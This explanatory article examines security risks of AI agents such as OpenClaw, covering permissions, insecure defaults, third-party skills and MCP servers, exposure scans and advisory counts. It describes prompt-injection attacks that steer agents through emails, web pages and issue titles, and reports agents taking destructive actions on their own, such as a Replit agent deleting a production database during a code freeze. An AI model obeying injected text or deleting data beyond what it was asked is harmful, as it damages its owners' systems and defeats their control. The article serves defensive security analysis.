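# Security risks of autonomous AI agents with broad permissions, insecure default settings and third-party plugins

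## What are permissions, defaults and plugins in agent software?

An AI agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it choose and carry out actions over many steps. This program, called the harness, is ordinary software that reads the model's text and acts on it, for example by running a command, sending an email or deleting a file. With a chatbot, a person decides what to do with the text. The harm an agent can do depends on what its owner lets it reach (its permissions), the settings it ships with (its defaults) and add-ons made by other people (plugins). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six government cyber security agencies from five countries, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

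### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built it as a "weekend project" (Binns, 2026). Simon Willison (2026) went through the project's version history and found that it began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, although many accounts give its original name as Clawdbot. It became Clawdis in December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. The change to Moltbot followed a legal challenge from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, according to ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents* (2026).

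OpenClaw is the fastest-growing project in the history of the code-hosting site GitHub, according to *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026), a post on GitHub's own blog. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 330,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 advisories filed by security researchers between the end of January and mid-April 2026. One of the project's leading maintainers had already told people who cannot use a command line that it was "far too dangerous a project for you to use safely", ARY News reported.

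### One message, step by step

Suppose the owner sends the agent a WhatsApp message asking it to find an invoice in the email inbox and enter the amount in a spreadsheet.

The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to one messaging service. Each of the 15 adapters checks the sender against a list of approved people. By default, a stranger who writes to the agent receives a pairing code, and OpenClaw ignores the message until the owner approves the code. OpenClaw relies on the messaging service to identify the sender. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them, so approving a sender also grants this authority.

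The adapter passes the message to the gateway, a long-running process that holds the connections to all the owner's messaging accounts. The owner's control programs, including a desktop app and a web page, connect to the same process. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway listens by default on 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Callers normally have to present a token or a password. Anyone who does so, or who can edit the configuration folder on disk, counts as a trusted operator. An operator who moves the gateway to a public address exposes it to the whole internet.

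Next the harness assembles the context, all the text the model will receive for this step. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the harness combines a base prompt, text from installed skills, a set of standing files and the conversation so far. Skills are instruction packages, often written by strangers. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that skills enter with operator-level trust, so the harness treats their text as if it came from the person in charge.

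The harness then sends the context to the model, which may run on the owner's hardware or on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. If it runs on a company's servers, the owner trusts that company with everything in the context. The model returns either a text reply or a tool call, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its parameters. For the invoice, the model might first call a tool that reads email.

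Before it runs the tool, the harness checks the call against a schema, a formal description of the parameters the tool accepts. This catches missing or malformed parameters, but it cannot establish whether the owner would want the action. OpenClaw can restrict commands to an approved list or hold them until a person confirms, but on a standard installation commands run without asking for confirmation. The developers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" in the OpenClaw trust model.

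Commands run on the host, the computer where OpenClaw is installed. OpenClaw supports a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files, networks and processes that a program can reach, but the owner has to switch it on. Without it, commands have full access to the host's files and processes. The result of each tool call, here the text of the invoice, goes back into the context and the model runs again, until it replies without calling another tool. Once the invoice is added, the context contains text from a sender the owner never approved. By default, one attempt by a model can last up to 48 hours, enough time for a long chain of actions that nobody watches.

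OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files that the agent writes to, and the harness loads the main one, MEMORY.md, at the start of a session. A sentence the agent saves today can therefore be in its context next week. The developers keep material from untrusted sources out of the background process that promotes daily notes into this file. They also warn that memory "does not enforce policy", so a note to ask before paying an invoice reminds the model to ask but doesn't block the payment if it fails to.

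### Permissions and default settings

A permission is anything the agent is technically able to do or read, whether or not the task needs it. The invoice task needs only one email and one spreadsheet, but operating systems grant rights by user account, so an agent running under the owner's account can normally open every file the owner can. With access to a shell, the interface through which programs issue commands, the agent can also do nearly anything that the software on the machine can do. An account token is a string of characters that an online service accepts in place of a password, so an agent that holds one can act there as the owner.

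Permissions that are listed separately can combine in ways the list doesn't make obvious. OpenClaw stores its WhatsApp credentials and its logins for model providers in files under the owner's home folder, next to transcripts of past sessions. An agent with unrestricted file access can therefore read these credentials, and if it also has shell access, it can send them elsewhere.

Under the long-standing security rule of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its current task requires. Telling the model in a prompt to leave other files alone does not satisfy this rule, because the model can still access them. OpenClaw's developers describe such instructions as "soft guidance only" and say that hard limits come from tool policies, approvals, sandboxes and lists of approved senders.

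A default setting is the configuration that a user gets by changing nothing. OpenClaw's defaults are fairly strict about who gets access, since the gateway requires a login and strangers have to wait for approval. They are loose about what agents can do after that. Besides the missing prompts and the absent sandbox, any agent with tools can by default read the transcripts of every other agent on the same gateway. The developers justify this by assuming that each gateway serves one person or a team whose members trust each other, and they do not support gateways that hostile users share. That assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant, but it covers only the people with access, and an agent with a trustworthy owner can still read untrustworthy text.

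### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the model treats text in material the agent reads as instructions from the user. Wang and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise a web page in which someone has hidden an instruction to disclose other parts of the context. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the user's request for a summary no longer determines what the agent does. The invoice in the example above could contain a similar instruction.

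The weakness arises because the base prompt, the owner's request, the email and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the language model in one stream of text, and the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with databases, which faced a similar attack and have a dependable remedy. A program can send the database a query template through one channel and the user's values through another, so the database never interprets a value as part of the query. The paper makes this comparison for skills, but it applies to anything else in the model's context.

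Some models resist prompt injection better than others, and OpenClaw advises owners to use the strongest recent model for any agent with tools. The harness also helps a little by putting markers around outside content to label it as untrusted, and by removing special character sequences that an attacker could use to imitate the start of a new speaker's turn. But the markers are only text in the same stream as the outside content, and the developers write that prompt injection "is not solved".

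Strict control over who may message the agent does not remove the risk of prompt injection either, because the agent still reads search results, attachments and web pages even when its owner is the only sender. The maintainers normally close reports of prompt injection that do not also show a way around the login, the tool policy or the sandbox. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, since a patch to the harness cannot repair the model, but it means operators should not expect an update to remove the weakness.

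### Skills, MCP servers and bundles

In the broad sense, a plugin is any third-party add-on for an agent, but vendors often use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* defines a plugin as an installable package that can contain skills, an MCP server or both, while OpenClaw reserves the term "native plugin" for code that runs inside the gateway process. Owners can find add-ons in public catalogues called registries, such as OpenClaw's ClawHub.

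A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. The one required file, SKILL.md, opens with a name and a short description, followed by free-form instructions for a job, such as extracting tables from PDF files. Li and colleagues describe how the text reaches the model in stages. At start-up, the harness loads only the name and description of each installed skill. When the model matches a description to the request, the agent reads the full instructions, and it opens further files or runs scripts if the instructions call for them. The model receives a script's output but not its source code, so a script can do things that don't appear in its output.

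The format does not limit a skill to what its description says. Li and colleagues define *A* as all the actions open to the agent and *D* as the actions that a skill declares. The user approves the skill based on *D*, but its instructions can direct the agent to any action in *A*, so the approval also covers every action in *A* outside *D*. For the PDF skill on an agent with a shell and access to email, that leaves a very large set of undeclared actions. Skill authors can list the tools a skill may use in an optional field, but the standard does not require a harness to enforce it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, applies the field, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents does not read it.

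An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard released in November 2024. Without a common protocol, connecting *M* applications to *N* services could take *M* × *N* custom integrations; with MCP, each application and each service needs only one. The server supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema. The harness loads these descriptions into the context, the model selects a tool, and the server runs it. Servers can run on a remote machine or as local processes that the harness starts, and a local server may have all the rights of the user's account. An MCP tool is more precisely specified than a skill because its parameters are typed, but its description is still text written by a third party and placed in the same context as the owner's request.

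A bundle packs several of these parts together, such as skills, settings for MCP servers, and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set moments. OpenClaw loads a native plugin's code modules into the gateway but doesn't do this for a bundle. An MCP server inside the bundle can still start processes, so someone who installs a bundle for its written instructions may also get a running program.

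| Format | What reaches the model's context | Where its code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Name and description at start-up, full instructions on use, output of scripts | On the host or in a sandbox, through the agent's own tools |
| MCP server | Tool names, descriptions and results | In a separate process, local or remote |
| Native OpenClaw plugin | Any text that the plugin adds | Inside the gateway process |
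| Bundle | Text from the skills and tools it contains | Depends on the parts |

### Who can cause harm

An attacker can attempt prompt injection without a password or an account on the gateway, by putting text in an email, shared document or web page and waiting for an agent to read it. The model may ignore the text. If it doesn't, the agent's permissions limit what the attack can do.

Plugin authors have a more direct route, because the harness loads their text as instructions. They can publish under any identity, since Li and colleagues observe that no skill marketplace requires a verified one. They still have to get somebody to install the plugin, but a person who takes over an existing plugin, for example with the author's stolen login, inherits all its users. Approval applies to a skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its text, so altered instructions run without new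 approval.

The gateway treats anyone who reaches the control interface with a valid token or password as an operator. An operator can have the agent run commands on the host without deceiving the model.

An agent can also do damage when nobody attacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they require restarts. A vague request from a well-meaning owner can lead to similar harm. Sender lists and plugin reviews do not prevent these errors, and only the agent's permissions limit how far the damage can extend.

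## Why are broad permissions dangerous even without a software bug?

A program can do harm even when all its code works as intended, if someone else can influence how it uses its permissions. Norm Hardy's classic 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

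Hardy found no faulty line to repair. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the permission. Checking the file name would not have helped much, since users had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler acted on two authorities, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one applied to a particular write. A program in this position is a confused deputy: someone who lacks its high privileges induces it to use them on their behalf.

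Agents are more exposed to this than the compiler was. The compiler's programmers knew which input was a file name supplied by the user, whereas a language model may mistake a stranger's email for the owner's request. If the email asks for messages to be forwarded and the model complies, the mail service receives a valid request from the owner's account. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists confused deputy attacks among the threats that arise once a model can use tools. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) recounts Adnan Khan's description of an attack on the programming agent Cline. The attack began with the title of an issue filed on the project's GitHub page. An agent that sorted incoming issues read the title, and the attack led from there to Cline's production releases.

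Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but a user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them to give. For the invoice task, the agent would similarly receive access to only the email and the spreadsheet. This would limit the damage but not eliminate the confusion, because the email could still influence what the model writes in the spreadsheet.

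### How agents come to hold too many rights

An agent gets most of its unnecessary permissions from the account it runs under, and companies often choose an account with broader access than a single user's. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes a common arrangement in which agents share a service account (one that belongs to software rather than a person) with wide access and credentials that never expire. Anyone who takes over one agent can then use all of the account's access.

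Read access alone can be too broad. *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026), a CIO.com column, describes a test attack on an internal IT-support agent that could read support tickets, policy documents and a staff directory, and could draft replies but not send them. Within two hours, a routine ticket had led the agent to piece together a planned reorganisation that nobody involved had clearance to discuss, even though every tool call was within policy. This is one tester's account of one system, but the problem is general because an administrator approves each source separately, while the agent can read them all together.

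Permissions also accumulate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) reproduces a prompt in which Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, asks the user to approve a script that replaces one word in one file. One of the options tells Codex not to ask again for that type of editing command, so a user who picks it to avoid interruptions also approves edits to other files. In another case, a user of the programming tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

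Connections between online accounts raise a similar problem. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, a user approves a consent screen once and the connected service receives a token for the account. The account provider then normally checks whether the token is valid and covers the type of request, but not whether the request matches what the user intended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent has authority to take.

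In 2026, intruders used such a grant to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications. A Vercel employee used an AI product from Context.ai that had access to the employee's Google work account. The security company Trend Micro traces the attack to about February, when malware infected Context.ai. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News (2026), Context.ai said it blocked an intruder in its cloud systems in March and later learned that the intruder "appears to have used a compromised OAuth token to access Vercel's Google Workspace". It added that Vercel was not a customer.

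According to Vega's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026), the attacker needed no new approval because the existing grant was enough to take over the employee's account. From there, the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel encrypted its customers' environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and keys, but an intruder could list any that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and said in a later update, quoted in TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*, that the compromise of Context.ai's OAuth app might affect "hundreds of users across many organizations". None of these reports mentions a model following a hostile instruction. The AI product mattered because it held a lasting grant to a work account, and anyone who stole that grant could use it too.

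### Three capabilities that together allow theft

An attacker who works through the model can steal data only if three conditions hold, which Willison (2025) lists in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. The untrusted content brings the attacker's instructions to the model, and the outside communication gives the data a route back to the attacker. If any of the three conditions is missing, the theft fails even if the model fully follows the injected instructions.

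This makes the argument useful for people who cannot judge how well a model resists attack. Removing a capability works however the attack is worded. Willison distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

The three capabilities can come from separate plugins, each harmless alone, so an owner who installs several MCP servers may combine them without noticing. A single server can also provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that could leak the private code.

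Willison considers the route for sending data out generally the easiest of the three to cut, but it is easy to overlook. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects cases in which a restriction looked sufficient but was not. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval, but only to the user's own inbox. Those messages could include images stored on outside servers, so opening a message could trigger a web request that carried data to an attacker. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. OpenAI states that the setting does not stop prompt injections from appearing in what ChatGPT reads, and that they can still distort an answer.

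Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously, and Meta asks for human approval or another reliable check. Adding "change state" extends the rule to deletions, payments and altered records. An agent may also switch from one permitted pair to another during a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

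Both arguments depend on models sometimes obeying hostile text, which recent models do less often. Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested programming agents in 72 attack scenarios in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions in place of a human. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that the mode could stop a malicious software package whose set-up instructions look routine.

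*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) also gives reason for caution. It summarises work in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke 12 published defences by adjusting their attacks over many attempts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The Anthropic result is an advance for people who use those models in that product, but it does not apply to an OpenClaw owner who runs a weaker model with no comparable screening.

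### One mailbox grant, and how to split it

One example, which Meta also uses, is an assistant that summarises new email and sends replies. The owner approves full access to the mailbox on a single consent screen, which gives the assistant all three capabilities. It reads text from anyone who knows the address, has access to private correspondence and password-reset messages, and can write to any address. An attacker only has to send an email that causes the model to find the reset messages and forward them.

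Now suppose the owner sets up two agents with different permissions. One, the reader, can open mail and display a summary, but it cannot send, delete or contact websites. The other, the sender, can send mail but cannot access the inbox. It works from the owner's typed instructions and a few fixed fields that the reader fills in, such as an amount and a date. A hostile email may still take control of the reader, but the reader has no way to transmit the private data it holds.

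If the reader agent passes a free-text summary to the second agent, the summary can contain hostile instructions, and the pair has the same weakness as the single assistant. Passing only fixed fields is safer because ordinary code can reject anything that is not a number or a date.

| Aim of a hostile email | One assistant with full access | Separate reader and sender |
|---|---|---|
| Forward private mail to the attacker | Possible | Prevented, unless the summary can load outside images or the owner clicks a hostile link |
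| Delete messages to hide the theft | Possible | Prevented by a read-only grant |
| Put a false amount or account number in the summary | Possible | Still possible |
| Control the wording of outgoing mail | Possible | Possible if free text passes to the sender; limited to the fields otherwise |

The false summary is the most troublesome of the remaining attacks. Meta classifies misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, but an owner who pays an invoice to a false account number may lose more than one whose newsletters leak. The owner can reduce this risk by checking payment details against a source other than the email.

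The split is also less convenient, since the sending agent cannot answer a stranger's question it has never seen. Meta offers two less drastic designs that keep a single agent. In one, the agent processes mail only from trusted senders, which fails if an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account. In the other, the agent reads all mail but sends messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

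Ready-made tools often come with all three capabilities. Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, examined what Help Net Security describes as "hundreds" of popular MCP servers and skills. Of the MCP servers that could communicate externally, half also took in untrusted input and had access to sensitive data within the same tool set. This figure measures capabilities, not successful thefts. It may understate how many agents have all three, because an agent can get a missing capability from a second server.

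### Destruction needs fewer ingredients

An attacker who wants to wipe files does not need a way to send data out. Willison acknowledged that the trifecta covers only theft and welcomed Meta's addition of state changes, but he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that processes untrusted input and can change state can still cause harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can alter only things that do not matter to its user. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's answer is consistent, but it relies on the owner to recognise in advance everything that matters, and few people would list a folder of family photographs as a sensitive system.

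Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) goes further and argues that the Rule of Two failed in two incidents from July 2025. In one, a hacker used a pull request to add instructions to Amazon Q, a programming assistant, telling it to wipe local files and delete cloud resources. By Meta's definitions, all three properties were present, so the rule would have required supervision. Security Boulevard counts only two because no data left the machine, but deleting files is a change of state, and a company's cloud account is a sensitive system.

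In a second incident, a coding agent from Replit, a company that offers online programming tools, deleted a production database (the live data behind a working application) containing more than 1,200 executive records. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and no attacker was involved. Security Boulevard attributes the deletion to hallucination and notes that the agent should never have had permission to run such commands. The freeze evidently had not removed that permission. If the agent had had only read access, the database would have rejected the command.

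An agent like Replit's can satisfy Meta's Rule of Two and still delete a company's database. One of Meta's own examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems, provided that it reads no untrusted text. Meta says that the rule is not sufficient protection against agent mistakes or excessive privileges. The ability to change data is widespread. According to Security Boulevard, Noma found that 60% of the MCP servers and 57% of the skills in its sample could change state or data.

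### What 290 reports of damaged files show

To find patterns in such accidents, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub issues (205), and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports covered 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labelled the first 100 by hand, then had an agent label the whole set and reviewed its output.

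A report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168 of them, the harness to 218 and the user to 105.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Model took an action that did not match the user's intent | 130 |
| Model did not follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| Model followed a prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness's protections failed | 147 |
| Harness's fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
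| User had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| Approval prompt did not reveal what the command would do | 31 |

Prompt injection appears in about 7% of the reports, and ordinary mistakes are far more common. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named `~`, which the command line interprets as the user's home directory, and erased that directory instead. In 28 cases, the harness had dropped the user's instruction from the context when it condensed a long session, so a model that followed instructions better would not have helped.

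The harness failures usually involved a restriction that blocked one way of reaching a file but not another. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but not shell commands, so an agent could use the shell to read files that the file tools blocked. The users who had turned on automatic approval often did so because of approval fatigue, to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

These counts do not measure how often agents damage files, since nobody knows how many sessions ended without incident. They probably also understate theft, because copying a password leaves the original in place and is harder to notice than a missing folder. The cases in which the victim never found out came from security researchers.

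Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% of those with a known location harmed system files, personal files or secrets outside the project the agent was working on. Tighter permissions could have prevented much of this. The remaining damage fell inside the project, where a programming agent needs write access to do its job. Recovering from that damage depends on copies that the agent cannot alter. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, is not enough because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete along with everything else. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

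## What goes wrong when agents ship with weak default settings?

An attacker can control an agent without deceiving the model if the agent accepts commands from anyone. On 25 January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet, according to MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques. The researcher read the credentials of connected services from OpenClaw's configuration file. They then typed requests into the chat window and used the agent's skills to get root access (full administrative control) inside the agent's container, a packaged environment that separates a program from the rest of the machine.

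This worked only because outsiders could reach the interface and get in, the configuration file held usable credentials, and nothing stopped the commands from running.

### What each setting allows

A gateway that listens on 0.0.0.0, rather than the local address 127.0.0.1, uses all of the computer's network interfaces, so anyone who can send traffic to the machine can try to connect. For a laptop at home, this usually means other devices on the same network, but a rented server with a public address and no firewall is open to the whole internet. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, published by the security company Hunt.io, identified more than 17,500 exposed instances, 98.6% of them on cloud or hosting services.

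If the control interface doesn't require a login, anyone who reaches it can use the agent as its owner would. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, warned in January that this gives whoever finds the instance "essentially full system access."

Credentials stored in plain text let an intruder do damage beyond the machine. Tenable, which sells tools for finding security flaws, notes that OpenClaw's credential files are unencrypted. Encrypting them would help only partly, because an agent that works unattended also needs access to the key. Intruders also had other ways to obtain tokens. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the gateway began removing credentials from its replies to configuration requests only in version 2026.2.6, and Suwansathit and colleagues describe an advisory about Telegram tokens written to a log. A copied token works from another computer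 until the owner revokes it, even if the owner has closed the gateway.

OpenClaw's standard installation runs commands without confirmation, so anyone with access to the chat can also run shell commands. Confirmation prompts would help less against an intruder in the chat than against a misled model. Since version 2026.1.24, an operator can approve commands from within the chat, and an intruder with operator access could presumably approve them too.

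### What OpenClaw's defaults were, and when they changed

Secondary sources disagree about whether OpenClaw listened on all interfaces by default. Techzine and HEAL Security, both relaying research by the security company SecurityScorecard, report that it did. The SANS Internet Storm Center and *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, which runs an internet-wide search engine, report that it listened only locally.

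OpenClaw's repository supports the second account for ordinary computers. In OpenClaw's *fix* (2026), a code change from late January, the documentation gives the local address as the default both before and after the edit. Even before this change, the gateway would not start on a wider address without a login.

By default, the gateway did not require a login on its local address, so any program on the machine could connect and change its configuration unless the owner had set a token or password. The set-up wizard generated a token, so this mainly affected people who skipped the wizard or later removed the login.

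Version 2026.1.29 closed this gap by removing the no-login mode. A gateway with no token or password now refused connections, except those through Tailscale Serve, a private-network service that identifies the user itself. In version 2026.2.19, OpenClaw (2026) made the gateway generate and save a token at start-up if it found none. The same version brought back the no-login mode for owners who deliberately choose it on a local address, with warnings in the built-in security audit. This is a reasonable compromise, since an owner can no longer end up with an open gateway by forgetting a step.

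OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) also changed who could message the agent, introducing the rule that strangers must wait for approval. Its release notes urged owners to update as soon as possible.

Containers are an exception to local-only listening. As of October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway that detects it is in a container listens on all network interfaces (0.0.0.0) unless the owner chooses another setting. A container has its own internal network, so a gateway listening only on the container's 127.0.0.1 would be unreachable even from the host computer. The gateway still will not start this way without a login. But owners may expose it by accident, because traffic to ports published by Docker, the most common container software, can bypass the host's ordinary firewall rules.

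According to the current documentation, SecurityScorecard's description therefore fits containers but not a regular installation. Scans may have encouraged the mistake, since they find only gateways that someone has made reachable, and a researcher who sees thousands of those could easily assume that gateways are reachable by default.

### Why a local address was not enough protection

Many owners who kept the local address still exposed their gateway through a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and forwards them to another program on the same machine. The gateway automatically trusted connections from 127.0.0.1. Bitdefender explains that a stranger's request forwarded by the proxy also came from that address, so the gateway approved it. Checking only the listening address would not have revealed this exposure.

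OpenClaw tightened its handling of forwarded connections in version 2026.1.24-3. The October documentation describes a stricter rule, under which a gateway with a token or password rejects requests through a local proxy that the owner has not listed as trusted. Owners can still misconfigure the list, but an unlisted proxy now causes an error, whereas before it gave access.

Attackers could also get around the local address through the owner's web browser. A researcher at the security company depthfirst discovered CVE-2026-25253 (CVE numbers identify publicly catalogued flaws) and, Tenable reports, combined two findings to run code on the victim's machine. The control page keeps the gateway's access token in the browser. One click by the owner on a crafted link was enough to make the page connect to the attacker's server and send it the token.

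A stolen token is of little direct use against a gateway that outside computers cannot reach. But the owner's browser can reach the gateway at 127.0.0.1 because it runs on the same computer, and it also runs code from the websites the owner visits. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the flaw as cross-site WebSocket hijacking, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. A WebSocket is a lasting two-way connection between a web page and a server. Browsers have traditionally let any website open one to any address and left the server to check which site is connecting. If the server doesn't check, a malicious page in the owner's browser can pass the attacker's commands to a local gateway.

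Requiring a login would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker steals the credential that the login checks. HEAL Security says the flaw was fixed in version 2026.1.29, the same release that removed the no-login mode. Since version 2026.2.3, a client pointed at a different gateway no longer automatically sends its saved credentials there.

### What the internet scans counted

Companies that sell security products published most of the counts of exposed OpenClaw instances. Censys recorded the first surge, from about 1,000 instances to more than 21,000 in under a week. SecurityScorecard produced the February totals reported by Techzine and by Constantinescu (2026) in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. Two later counts used Censys' search engine. One was a live check by Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks, reported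 by VentureBeat. The other came from *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a post on the small security blog CyberDesserts, which gave its query in full.

| Date in 2026 | Instances | Reported by | What the scan counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" |
| Early February | 40,214 | Techzine | Services showing OpenClaw's browser icon |
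| 12 February | Over 135,000 | Constantinescu | SecurityScorecard's running total |
| 24 March | About 500,000 | VentureBeat | Results of a live Censys search |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Services on four ports that Censys labelled as OpenClaw and had scanned within about a day |

These figures do not form a trend. SecurityScorecard's count rose from 24,034 to 40,214 during one investigation, partly because it switched from matching page titles to matching icons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* adds that the 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, so there were probably fewer machines than instances. The 135,000 total was far above others reported the same day. SecurityScorecard updates its public dashboard every 15 minutes, which explains small differences between articles but hardly a threefold one.

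The count near 500,000 came a week before CyberDesserts' count of 63,070, although accounts that quote only the figures can make it look like later growth. Claw Times, retelling the VentureBeat interview, adds that Maor's check had shown 230,000 a week earlier. It is much more likely that the two searches counted different things than that the number fell eightfold in a week. CyberDesserts' figure is easier to interpret because anyone can inspect the query, but it probably misses some reachable gateways. Hunt.io found many on the standard web ports, 80 and 443, which CyberDesserts did not search. CyberDesserts also reports a 53% fall since February, but it gets this by comparing its own count with SecurityScorecard's 135,000.

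An attacker who can reach a gateway can't necessarily get into it. Censys found that most of the instances it could see required a token. Techzine reports that 23,505 of the 40,214 instances in SecurityScorecard's sample showed an active control panel. Those panels may also require a login.

Estimates of how many instances were vulnerable require similar care. Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard considered 63% of its sample vulnerable. HEAL Security reports that 78% of exposed instances ran versions older than the fix for CVE-2026-25253, and VentureBeat reports that attackers could exploit 15,200 instances through a known flaw. Running an old version is a real weakness, but attackers can exploit CVE-2026-25253 only if the owner clicks a link, and the flaw also threatens gateways that scans cannot detect. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach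 activity, but this does not establish that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

The counts also miss part of the risk. If an owner closes the port, the agent disappears from the scan but keeps all its permissions and can still read hostile text. A company that scans only its own registered addresses will not find an agent that an employee runs on a personal cloud account with work credentials. CyberDesserts also cites the monitoring company GreyNoise, which on 31 March saw 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software uses that port too, so not all of the probes were aimed at agents.

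Scans found tens of thousands of reachable gateways during February and March. They do not show how many would have let in a stranger without a token, the most important number for judging the login default.

### What 470 advisories have in common

A login that is on by default protects an agent only if every route into the software enforces it. To study how well OpenClaw did this, Suwansathit and colleagues analysed its 470 advisories (notices describing a security flaw) from early 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 between 31 January and 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while developers were still merging the first fixes, and 247 more by 15 April. The study sorts the flaws by component and by the attack stage in which they are useful, and for selected cases compares the code before and after the fix.

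| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Filter that decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugin and skill distribution | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three other components | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the command filter had the largest share, at 24%, but by April the gateway and the channels had overtaken it.

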